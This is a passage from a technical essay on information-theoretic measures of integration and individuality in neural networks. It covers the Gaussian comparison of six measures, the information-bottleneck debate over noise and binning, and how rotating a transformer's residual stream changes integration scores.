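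Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the distance from the system to the nearest one without connections between parts:

Φ_G = min_q D(p(X,X′) ‖ q(X,X′)), subject to q(M_k′|X) = q(M_k′|M_k).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p. The constraint removes influence between parts but allows them to be correlated at any one moment.

Causal density is an average of directed flows. The transfer entropy from part i to part j is the information that i's present adds about j's future when the present of every other part, including j, is known:

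TE(i→j) = I(M_i; M_j′ | all parts except i),

CD = [1/(r(r−1))] Σ TE(i→j), over all ordered pairs of the r parts.

For A and B, the flow from B to A is 1 bit and the flow from A to B is 0, so the causal density is half a bit. Causal density is zero for parts that don't interact, and near zero for parts so strongly coupled that none adds information the others don't already provide.

### The Gaussian case

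All six measures become tractable if the activations are jointly Gaussian. With Σ(X) for the matrix of covariances between the variables in X, mutual information is a ratio of determinants:

I(X;X′) = ½ log₂ [det Σ(X′) / det Σ(X′|X)],

Σ(X′|X) = Σ(X′) − Σ(X′,X) Σ(X)⁻¹ Σ(X,X′).

The second matrix is the covariance that remains in the next state once the present one is known. In a linear system X′ = AX + ε, where A is a matrix of connection strengths and ε is fresh noise, what remains is the covariance of the noise. (Without noise this determinant is zero, which is how the information in a deterministic network becomes infinite.)

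Mediano and colleagues begin with two nodes. Each node's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise of variance 1. The noise at the two nodes has correlation c, as if part of it came from a common source. When c = 0, each node has a variance of 1.89 and their covariance is 0.89. The determinant is 1.89² − 0.89² ≈ 2.78, the determinant of the noise is 1, and the time-delayed mutual information is ½ log₂ 2.78 ≈ 0.74 bits. The other formulas give these values, in bits:

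| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Decoder-based | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Geometric | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With the connections held fixed, increasing the shared noise quadruples one measure, leaves another unchanged, brings three close to zero and makes one negative. As c approaches 1, the nodes become copies of each other, and Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should then approach zero. Integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density do so, but stochastic interaction grows without limit. It is less clear whether the geometric measure should approach zero, because the connections it is meant to quantify are equally strong at every c.

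### The comparison on eight nodes

Mediano and colleagues ran their main experiments on linear Gaussian networks of eight nodes. They considered only cuts into two parts of four nodes each, without correcting for the size of the parts, to keep the definitions separate from the problem of searching for the weakest cut.

They took a weighted network that an evolutionary search had optimised for high whole-minus-sum information, and varied its overall connection strength and the correlation of the noise. Stochastic interaction again grew without limit as the noise became more correlated. The decoder-based measure and causal density fell, but less steeply than in the two-node network. Integrated synergy, which had dropped almost to zero there, rose slightly. Whole-minus-sum information did not become negative.

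Next, they fixed the noise at zero correlation and compared six wiring patterns, each scaled to the same overall coupling (a spectral radius of 0.9, where 1 is the limit of stability). The six measures produced only three different rankings, and the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system matched one of them:

| Network | Whole-minus-sum; decoder-based | Integrated synergy; geometric; time-delayed mutual information | Stochastic interaction; causal density |
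|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted network optimised for whole-minus-sum | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Binary network optimised for whole-minus-sum | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Small-world network (a two-way ring with two long-range links) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Two-way ring | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agreement at the top and bottom is encouraging, but the middle column is less so. Time-delayed mutual information involves no cut, yet it ranks these networks exactly as integrated synergy and the geometric measure do, so ranking them did not require a comparison with parts.

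The order also contradicts the usual idea of a complex network. A simple ring comes first by four of the six measures, and the ranking by small-world index, a standard measure of network structure, has a correlation of about −0.4 with most of these rankings. The order also changes with the spectral radius of the networks. When it is 0.5, the two optimised networks overtake the ring and have the highest whole-minus-sum information.

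In their last experiment, Mediano and colleagues varied the connection density and noise correlation of random networks, averaging over 50 networks at each setting. Every measure except the geometric one was highest at an intermediate density. The decoder-based measure rose with noise correlation, although it had fallen in both earlier tests. Integrated synergy, the decoder-based and geometric measures, and causal density all peaked at intermediate values of the average correlation between nodes. Mediano and colleagues consider such a peak necessary for any measure of dynamical complexity, in which parts are both distinct and connected. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with the average correlation, and whole-minus-sum information mostly fell.

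Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density, and call the behaviour of whole-minus-sum information erratic. Unfortunately, two of the three they recommend were also among those with no known recipe for general continuous data:

| Measure | Can be negative | Recipe for arbitrary continuous distributions in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Yes | Nearest-neighbour estimators |
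| Stochastic interaction | No | Nearest-neighbour estimators |
| Integrated synergy | No | None |
| Decoder-based | No | None |
| Geometric | No | None |
| Causal density | No | Nearest-neighbour estimators |

The geometric measure is hard to calculate even for Gaussian variables, where it requires a numerical search over restricted models. Trained activations may not be Gaussian, so one has to check for each network whether a Gaussian fit is good enough.

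Mediano and colleagues also list stochastic interaction as the only one of the six measures that depends on the scale of the variables, on the grounds that differential entropy does. The listing seems to be a mistake. Rescaling a coordinate shifts the conditional entropy of its part and that of the whole by the same amount, so the difference between the parts' total and the whole doesn't change, as with mutual information. Tegmark's Gaussian formula for the same quantity is a ratio of determinants, in which the scaling factor cancels.

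The units of measurement can still affect the result through the choice of cut. Some definitions divide the loss at each cut by the entropy of the smaller part, so that very uneven cuts are not automatically selected as the weakest. For continuous variables this is a differential entropy, so switching from metres to millimetres can change which cut is the weakest. None of these results covers transformations that mix coordinates, such as a rotation of the axes.

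### Partial information decomposition

Integrated synergy depends on partial information decomposition, which the previous section used to separate what a system and its environment provide about the system's future. For two sources S₁ and S₂ and a target T, its four pieces, called atoms, are the shared information or redundancy R, the unique information U₁ and U₂, and the synergy Y. They must satisfy

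I(S₁;T) = R + U₁

I(S₂;T) = R + U₂

I(S₁,S₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Y.

With three equations and four unknowns, researchers must define one atom, usually redundancy, to determine the others. As Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, the problem gets worse with more sources. There are 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources, while the number of atoms follows the Dedekind numbers, which grow far faster. Three sources have 7 equations and 18 atoms, and four have 15 equations and 166 atoms.

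A popular choice for continuous data is minimum mutual information, which sets the redundancy R to the smaller of I(S₁;T) and I(S₂;T). It is easy to calculate and has a closed form for Gaussian variables, but it implies that the weaker source never has any unique information. For example, if the sources are cells A and B and the target is their joint next state (A′, B′), the target determines both A and B, so each source has 1 bit of information about it. Under this measure, that bit is redundant even though A and B are independent.

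Some researchers therefore require that two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that is a copy of both. Matthias and colleagues show that this requirement, a form of the identity property, is incompatible with non-negative atoms for three or more sources, provided that relabelling a variable's values makes no difference.

Their main theorem does not assume the identity property. It shows that no definition of redundancy can keep all three of these features of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it does not change under one-to-one relabelling, and it obeys a chain rule, so that information about a pair of targets is the information about one plus the information about the other given the first.

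The two cells are enough to show the conflict. The redundancy between A and B about the pair (A′, B′) should not depend on which target is taken first, but here it does. If B′ is first, A provides no information about it, because B′ equals B, so the redundancy is 0. Once B′ is known, B provides no further information about A′, so the redundancy is again 0, and the total is 0 bits. If A′ is first, neither cell alone provides any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. But once A′ is known, A and B each determine B′ completely, so the redundancy is 1 bit, and the total is 1 bit.

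A decomposition cannot have all three features. For activations, invariance under relabelling is hard to give up, because the scale of a unit is often arbitrary. If we keep it, we must either allow negative atoms or violate the chain rule. With two sources and one target, minimum mutual information violates the chain rule.

Another difficulty is that synergies about different targets are not separate portions of one total. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) observes that when the synergy that all the other variables provide about each variable is summed, the result can exceed the entropy of the entire system. For example, three bits that always contain an even number of ones have a joint entropy of 2 bits. Any two of them determine the third, though neither does so alone, which gives 1 bit of synergy about each bit and a sum of 3 bits.

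### Sixteen atoms over time

Partial information decomposition has a single target, so it does not divide a system's future into parts. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) extended it to integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which divides both the present and the future. In a system of two parts, information at the present step can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second or synergistic, and it can take any of the same four forms at the next step. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms, which add up to the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system. "Unique to 1 → unique to 1" is information that the first part stores, and "unique to 1 → unique to 2" is information that moves from the first part to the second. "Synergistic → synergistic" is information that is available only from both parts together at both steps.

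Solving for the sixteen unknowns requires sixteen equations. Mutual information supplies nine, one for each combination of a source (part 1, part 2 or both) with a target (the same three choices). A redundancy function for single targets supplies six more, three forward in time and three backward. *Beyond integrated information* shows that an expression for the information that is redundant at both time steps is enough to determine all the unknowns. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) adds that one can start from unique information or synergy instead, but this does not settle the dispute over redundancy.

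In this decomposition, whole-minus-sum information for two parts is the sum of nine atoms minus the atom that is redundant at both steps, which is why it can be negative. The nine are the seven atoms that begin or end in synergy and the two for plain transfer from one part to the other. Two cells that just swap values at every step therefore score 2 bits, the maximum, although neither cell's future depends on a combination of the two.

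How believable are the individual atoms? Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *DIPHINE*, use an extension of minimum mutual information to two time steps, in which redundancy is the smallest mutual information between any of the sources and any of the targets concerned. They note that it can produce negative atoms. It does so even for cells A and B. The rows of the table are the present step, the columns the next, and the values are in bits:

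| | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The entry for B's storage of its own value is right, and the table adds up to the correct 2 bits. The other entries are hard to interpret because one bit starts out redundant between two independent cells, and two atoms of −1 bit offset it. When a study of a trained network reports the size of a single atom, part of that number may come from the redundancy function.

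Until recently, ΦID was also limited to discrete or Gaussian data. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues remove that restriction by using one neural network to estimate all nine mutual informations from continuous samples. Adding and subtracting these estimates then gives the atoms. Under the same redundancy rule, integrated synergy is a difference between two mutual informations, so it too can now be estimated for non-Gaussian data if one accepts that rule.

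Estimation errors pass through the same additions and subtractions. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that the synergistic → synergistic atom is the hardest of the sixteen to estimate, and it is also the closest to the intuitive idea of a whole that exceeds its parts. The method works best with few parts because the number of atoms grows quickly. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes the set of atoms as the product of two ordinary decompositions, so three parts give 18 × 18 = 324 atoms and four give 27,556. For a latent with a thousand coordinates, a researcher has to group the coordinates into two parts or analyse them a pair at a time.

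## Treating a deterministic network as a random process

Most of the measures described so far assume that a system's present state leaves its next state partly uncertain. In a trained network, however, the activations in one layer usually fully determine those in the next. For continuous activations, this typically makes the time-delayed mutual information infinite. Researchers get finite values by adding noise or sorting activations into bins, so the values depend on the amount of noise or the width of the bins.

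### Infinite or constant information

Suppose a layer computes y = f(x), where x is continuous and f is invertible. The exact value of y then determines x to infinitely many digits, so the mutual information between X and Y is infinite. In the formula I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X), the term h(Y|X) is minus infinity because each x allows only one value of y.

Invertibility makes the argument easy but isn't necessary. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a proof that covers many common activation functions (the functions that turn a unit's summed input into its output), including tanh and leaky ReLU. The argument also holds for narrow layers because, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few activations.

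With a finite dataset, the mutual information is no longer infinite, but it is the same for any weights that give each input different activations. If there are 10,000 equally likely inputs, the activations identify the input, and the mutual information is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. A single unit usually takes a different value for every input too, so the mutual information for each part of the network is also 13.3 bits. Whole-minus-sum information for two parts is then 13.3 − 26.6 = −13.3 bits, for both trained and random networks.

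Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, note that one could calculate the mutual information exactly, because computers round every activation. But at ordinary precision hardly any two inputs produce the same activations, so the mutual information is again close to the constant. They recommend studying networks with low-precision activations, where different inputs can share a state.

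### How noise and bins set the value

Suppose a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise to a Gaussian activation, so that y = x + noise. If S is the variance of x and N the variance of the noise, then

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

A variance ratio of 100 gives 3.3 bits per dimension, and a ratio of 10,000 gives 6.6 bits. Over 768 independent dimensions, the width of a small language model, the totals are about 2,600 and 5,100 bits. The two cases use the same network and differ only in the noise, whose standard deviation is ten times smaller in the second.

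Bins work in much the same way. If T is the bin that y falls into, T is a function of x, so I(X;T) equals the entropy H(T). By the formula from the first section, this is about h(Y) − log₂ δ per dimension for narrow bins of width δ. Halving the width therefore adds about one bit per dimension, or 768 bits for the whole vector. (Nobody would see such totals by counting, because 10,000 samples can't yield more than 13.3 bits, a sampling error that a later section covers.)

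Adding noise of a fixed size also makes mutual information depend on the scale of the activations again. If we double a layer's activations and halve the weights applied to them, the network computes the same function, but each dimension contributes about one bit more to the mutual information. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but differ in mutual information once we assume noise.

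### Why whole-minus-sum information can diverge

For measures of integration, the problem is worse than an arbitrary scale, because the noise affects the whole and its parts differently. Suppose two independent units each have a variance of 1. At the next step, one unit holds their sum divided by √2 and the other holds their difference divided by √2, each with independent noise of variance σ² added. The pair as a whole carries log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits forward, which grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

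Each unit alone carries much less:

I(M₁;M₁′) = ½ log₂[(1 + σ²)/(½ + σ²)].

When information is calculated for the first unit alone, the second unit's contribution acts as noise with a variance of ½. Shrinking σ² doesn't remove this noise, so the first unit's information never exceeds half a bit. Whole-minus-sum information φ is the whole network's information, which grows without limit as σ² shrinks, minus the sum of the individual units' information, which stays below 1 bit.

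Even a very weak coupling eventually has this effect. The last column of the table is for a rotation by one degree, where each unit keeps almost all of its own value and receives only 1.7% of the other's. The table's values are in bits.

| Noise variance σ² | Whole | φ, equal mixing | φ, 1.7% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |

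Without mixing, φ is 0 at every noise level, because the information in the whole and in the parts grows at the same rate. In the limit of no noise, φ therefore separates these uncoupled units from coupled ones but doesn't measure how strongly the units are coupled. Dividing φ by the information of the whole doesn't solve this, because with 1.7% mixing the fraction rises from 0.7% to 41% over the three rows and approaches 100% as the noise vanishes. A single φ for a deterministic network is therefore nearly meaningless without the noise level, and a curve over several levels would be better.

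### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers in deep learning had already run into these problems in a dispute over why neural networks generalise, that is, perform well on new data. According to the information-bottleneck theory, a good internal representation T keeps what the input X says about the target Y and discards the rest. It minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets the balance between the two aims.

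In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both terms while training small networks on 4,096 equally likely inputs. They divided each unit's output range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. I(X;T) first rose and then fell for most of training. They called this fall "compression" and linked it to generalisation.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original tanh units, but it disappeared when they switched to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A model with one unit, whose input x is Gaussian and whose output is tanh(wx), shows why. As the weight w grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the binned information rises. As w grows further, nearly all outputs fall in the two outermost bins, near −1 and 1, and the binned information falls towards 1 bit. The true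 mutual information is infinite for any nonzero w. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along the unit's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network.

To find out what the binned estimates had been measuring, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. This makes the mutual information finite and a property of the network as it runs. In a classifier of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 barely changed the number of errors, which stayed at about 50. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, I(X;T) fell when activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned entropy tracked the same clustering, in networks with and without noise. The earlier researchers had therefore observed a real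 change in the geometry of the activations and mistaken it for a loss of information.

Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence against the link between compression and generalisation. When they prevented tight clusters by constraining the weights, compression almost vanished, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In his review of 20 studies, Geiger judges the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. He also explains that adding noise only for the analysis gives a geometric picture too, because the standard deviation of the noise, like the bin width, sets how close two points must be to count as one.

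Whether ReLU networks are found to compress information still depends partly on how their activity is binned. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev and colleagues adjusted the bins to the distribution of activity and found that fixed bins underestimated compression in a ReLU network.

One response since then has been to study networks whose information is finite by design. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks in which each hidden unit they analysed outputs 0 or 1. They relied on layers of at most about ten units so that they could estimate information by counting. Most of the networks compressed by at least 25%, but the rank correlation between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86 depending on the task and architecture. They suggest that a representation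 can lose information by discarding irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor with a mean of 1. This noise disappears where an activation is zero, so the mutual information could in principle become infinite. Earlier work had ruled this out for ReLU networks, and Adilova and colleagues prove that the information is also finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Across around 500 models, they found no simple relation between low mutual information and tight clusters, and some training settings reversed the sign of the correlation. One reason, which they show with a toy example, is that strong noise lowers mutual information even if the points are not clustered. This limits the earlier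 conclusion of Goldfeld and colleagues, who fixed the noise level within each experiment.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) still use a form of binning in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They replaced I(X;T) with a term based on synergy between input features and saw compression with five activation functions, whereas the standard measure showed it only with tanh. They defend binning as a fast way to follow trends, which seems fair, but this doesn't establish how much the trends depend on the bins.

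In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to large language models using soft bins. They scale each activation vector to unit length and spread its weight over 100 random directions, with the most weight on the nearest ones. As a 7-billion-parameter model trained, the input information rose and then fell, as the original theory predicts. They claim only that their estimate supports comparisons on the same data, not that it measures the true entropy of the activations. With 100 directions, their estimate of a layer's entropy can't exceed 6.6 bits, whereas the noise calculation above gave thousands.

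Another option is to measure the geometry directly. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) uses the spread of activations within each class to bound the superfluous information in a representation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) fits a decoder that reconstructs a layer's input from its output, and reports the share of variance it recovers. This share needs no added noise and can't exceed 1. In the example y = x + noise, raising the variance ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the mutual information but increases the share recovered only from 0.990 to 0.9999.

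Spiridonov and colleagues found that in seven of nine image networks, the share fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, not counting layers that read one pixel position at a time. The share depends on the type of decoder and gives more weight to directions with high variance. It also doesn't obey the chain rule of mutual information, so one can't simply substitute it into the formula for φ.

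### Choosing the inputs

If a network is deterministic, all the uncertainty in its activations comes from its inputs. If a researcher feeds a language model only legal contracts, its activations may vary little along directions where they vary widely over general web text. If the variance ratio along such a direction drops from 100 to 1, the direction's contribution falls from 3.3 bits to 0.5. Conklin and colleagues therefore use the same 10,000 samples of web text for every model.

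Barrett and Mediano raise a more basic objection to observed distributions. A system's statistics could change after a recording stops, so an observer can never know whether the record covers everything the system can do. An observed distribution therefore cannot define a quantity that is supposed to be intrinsic to a system. The objection is less serious for a practical measure, as long as the result is understood as describing a network together with a set of inputs.

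### Choosing the source of randomness

Adding noise after training is the easiest option, but it is also the hardest to justify because the network never runs with that noise. Noise that was present during training is easier to justify because the weights have adapted to it. Gaussian dropout has the further advantage that rescaling a layer also rescales its noise, so the mutual information doesn't change. Ordinary dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero, isn't enough to make the mutual information finite, because the remaining units can still determine the input exactly.

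Language models are random when they write because they draw each token from a probability distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each draw adds at most 15.6 bits of uncertainty. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so the mutual information between successive states is finite. But the model's full state keeps the activations for every earlier token. If different texts lead to different activations, the information carried into the next step equals the entropy of the text so far, which grows with every token and depends on the weights only through the text they produce. Even with token sampling, a researcher still has to decide how finely to distinguish activations.

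The state of a world model includes a random part z, whose distribution the network has learned, so the researcher doesn't choose the noise level. If z is discrete, as in *ARROW*, its capacity (160 bits there) also limits the mutual information between its successive values. The deterministic part h has no randomness of its own, so the information between its successive values can be infinite again over a continuous range of starting states. Measuring z alone avoids this but leaves out part of the state.

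### Choosing the clock

Whether a transformer's time steps are layers or tokens, the vector at one position is an incomplete state. In the notation of the first section, the next layer computes

x(i, l+1) = F(x(1, l), x(2, l), …, x(i, l)).

The texts "I flew to Paris because the" and "I flew to Rome because the" differ only in the city. Before the first layer, their vectors for the last word are identical, since the word and its position are the same. After the first layer, the vectors differ because attention has brought in information from "Paris" or "Rome". The vector at the last position is therefore not enough to determine its own value after the first layer.

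The exact vector in a later layer may identify the entire preceding text and so determine the next vector, but only through fine differences that any realistic amount of noise erases. At a finite resolution, the vector's own history helps to predict its future, because the change from one layer to the next shows what attention has just added, which is a clue to what it will add later. So the process isn't memoryless, which Φ requires it to be. A researcher who studies one position also treats the rest of the text as noise, which can make the mutual information look finite even though the network is deterministic.

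If each layer is a time step, the vectors at all positions together form a complete state. If each token is a time step instead, the complete state consists of the stored activations for all earlier tokens in every layer. This state gains new units at every step, so there is no fixed set of units to partition. The last layer's vector is a particularly poor choice of state in this case, because it affects the next position only through the sampled token, which carries at most 15.6 bits.

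Recurrent networks avoid this difficulty because their state stays the same size and the same update rule applies at every step. For a world model, the researcher must also record the actions or specify how the agent chooses them. Unrecorded actions are another source of noise.

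## How the choice of axes changes the result

The mutual information between successive states of a whole latent has a definite value once a researcher fixes the noise, the inputs and the time step. To measure integration or individuality, the researcher must also divide the latent into parts. The easiest choice is to treat each coordinate of the activation vector as a part, like a cell of an automaton, but the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary. Rotating the axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs the same but changes its integration or individuality score.

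### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation is a square matrix R with RᵀR = I, which preserves lengths and angles. Each block of a transformer reads the stream through a matrix W_read, does some computation f, and adds the result to the stream through a matrix W_write:

x_next = x + W_write f(W_read x).

Now replace every x with Rx, W_read with W_read Rᵀ, and W_write with R W_write. The block computes

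Rx + R W_write f(W_read RᵀR x) = R(x + W_write f(W_read x)) = R x_next.

Because RᵀR is the identity, f receives the same numbers as before, and its output goes into the rotated stream. The same holds for attention, which takes input from several positions at once, as long as every position has the same R. If we also multiply the initial token vectors by R, and multiply the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token) by Rᵀ on the right, all the scores stay the same.

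Normalisation complicates this slightly. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each read, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g_i:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √(Σ x_j² / d),

where the sum runs over all d coordinates. The denominator depends only on the length of x, so rotation doesn't affect it. The gains do depend on the axes, because stretching coordinate 5 and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then stretching coordinate 5. The solution is to multiply the gains into the read matrix that follows and set them all to 1 before rotating. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If we remove that mean from the token vectors and from everything the blocks write, the subtraction has no effect and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm.

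Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how well rescaling single coordinates could undo a rotation under RMSNorm if the gains stay in place. Rescaling almost perfectly undid a rotation that only swapped coordinates in pairs and flipped signs, with a relative error of 0.002, but the error was 0.33 for a rotation that mixed all the coordinates.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained language model with 200 million parameters, which used RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates. The rotations changed its test loss of about 3.02 nats by much less than retraining from a different random seed does, and this tiny change came from rounding.

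### The same two nodes on different axes

Rotation doesn't change the mutual information between successive states of the whole system, because the rotated state Rx is a one-to-one relabelling of x. It does change the parts, because each new coordinate is a mixture of old ones.

The two-node system from the comparison of integration measures shows how much the choice of axes matters. Each node's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus independent noise of variance 1. The pair's present state gives 0.737 bits of information about its next state, and each node's present value gives 0.306 bits about its own next value, so whole-minus-sum information is 0.737 − 0.306 − 0.306 ≈ 0.124 bits.

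Now describe the same system by the sum and the difference of the nodes, both divided by √2 so that the change is a rotation:

s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Since both nodes receive the same input, it cancels from their difference. The equations become

s′ = 0.8 s + noise and d′ = noise,

and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The sum carries 0.737 bits, the difference carries none, and whole-minus-sum information is zero. Between these two descriptions the score changes smoothly (values in bits):

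| Rotation from the node axes | First part | Second part | Whole-minus-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the nodes) | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.124 |
| 15° | 0.515 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 30° | 0.676 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 45° (sum and difference) | 0.737 | 0 | 0 |

The other five measures of integration are also zero on the sum and difference axes, because the parts neither influence each other nor correlate. All six are still zero if the nodes share noise with a correlation of 0.9, although they range from −0.65 to 1.24 bits when the same system is described by its nodes.

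The best candidate for an individual also changes with the axes. On the node axes, the two single-node candidates tie, with 0.306 bits of organismal individuality each. Neither is informationally closed, because each node adds 0.152 bits of information about the other's future. On the new axes, the sum is informationally closed and has 0.737 bits of organismal individuality, as much as the whole system. The difference has none.

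Rotation can also create integration. If s and d start as two non-interacting variables, rotating the axes by 45° produces 0.124 bits of integration between the new coordinates. For two neurons in a dish, the physical connections between the cells could justify using the node axes, but the coordinates of a residual stream have no such connections.

### Axes in trained models

If training leaves the axes arbitrary, models that start from different random weights should end up with unrelated axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine independently trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose stream has 512 dimensions. For each comparison, McCann ran two models on the same text and found the rotation that brought one model's activations closest to the other's. The distance between this rotation and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, compared with an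 expected 32.00 for a random rotation.

This figure alone is not very informative, because reordering the coordinates gives almost the same distance. McCann also looked for the reordering closest to each fitted rotation, and it was only about 7% closer to it than the identity matrix was, as expected for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations also had the distribution expected of random ones. McCann therefore found no sign of a general one-to-one match between the coordinates of different models.

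The evidence that the models are otherwise the same is weaker. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions) on one model and applied it to the others. From the third of the six layers on, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would. After the fitted rotation, it recovered 85–99% of the variance. But in a smaller model that McCann trained to track nested brackets, the autoencoder also recovered 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Good reconstruction therefore requires little more than the right covariance.

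A stricter test is whether the autoencoder's individual features respond to the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. A rotation therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the difference between the models.

Oskin found a similar freedom in the axes of 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. When two of these models were aligned by their output directions, their internal representations of concepts were about 90° apart, as unrelated directions would be. Oskin also drew a set of axes at random before training and added a penalty for correlations between activations along them. The models adopted these axes in their earlier layers and performed as well as before. An integration score that treats coordinates as parts could therefore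 differ between equally good models only because their random seeds differed. It could also change during training, since McCann found that the axes of one Pythia model had rotated substantially between an early checkpoint and the final one.

The coordinate axes of a trained model differ from randomly chosen ones. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues followed up on this finding in their own model, which had a 1,280-dimensional stream, and found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. A feature along a random direction would instead be spread across all 1,280 coordinates, with only about 3% of its size on each.

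To avoid relying on a threshold for outliers, Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should approximately follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3. Training therefore produced a privileged basis, a set of axes that differ statistically from others.

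They then looked for the cause:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the outliers at least as extreme.
- Rounding errors were an unlikely cause, because the rotated model worked just as well.
- When they placed a fixed random rotation between the stream and all the blocks during training, the loss was essentially the same. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the blocks used.
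- When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished from those coordinates too.

This left the optimizer, which Elhage and colleagues considered the most likely cause, though they did not claim to have proved it. Adam, the standard training algorithm, scales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates this dependence by rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

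If Adam is responsible for the privileged axes, models trained with newer optimizers may have different ones or none. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that simplified versions of two newer optimizers, SOAP and Muon, amount to taking steps in a rotated coordinate system derived from the gradients. But developers often still train the token vectors and the unembedding with Adam-style updates, so some preference for the stored axes could remain.

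*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that outlier coordinates generally act as a specialised module for predicting common tokens. This is a reason to examine them separately, but it provides little evidence about the other 95% or more of coordinates. Outliers also distort measures that rely on noise of a fixed size. If one coordinate varies 20 times as widely as another, it can contribute about log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 more bits, even if it matters no more to the computation.

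A useful control is to repeat the measurement after several random rotations, as Elhage and colleagues did with kurtosis. If the original coordinates score within the range of the rotated ones, they are no better as units than arbitrary directions.

### Units that the architecture fixes

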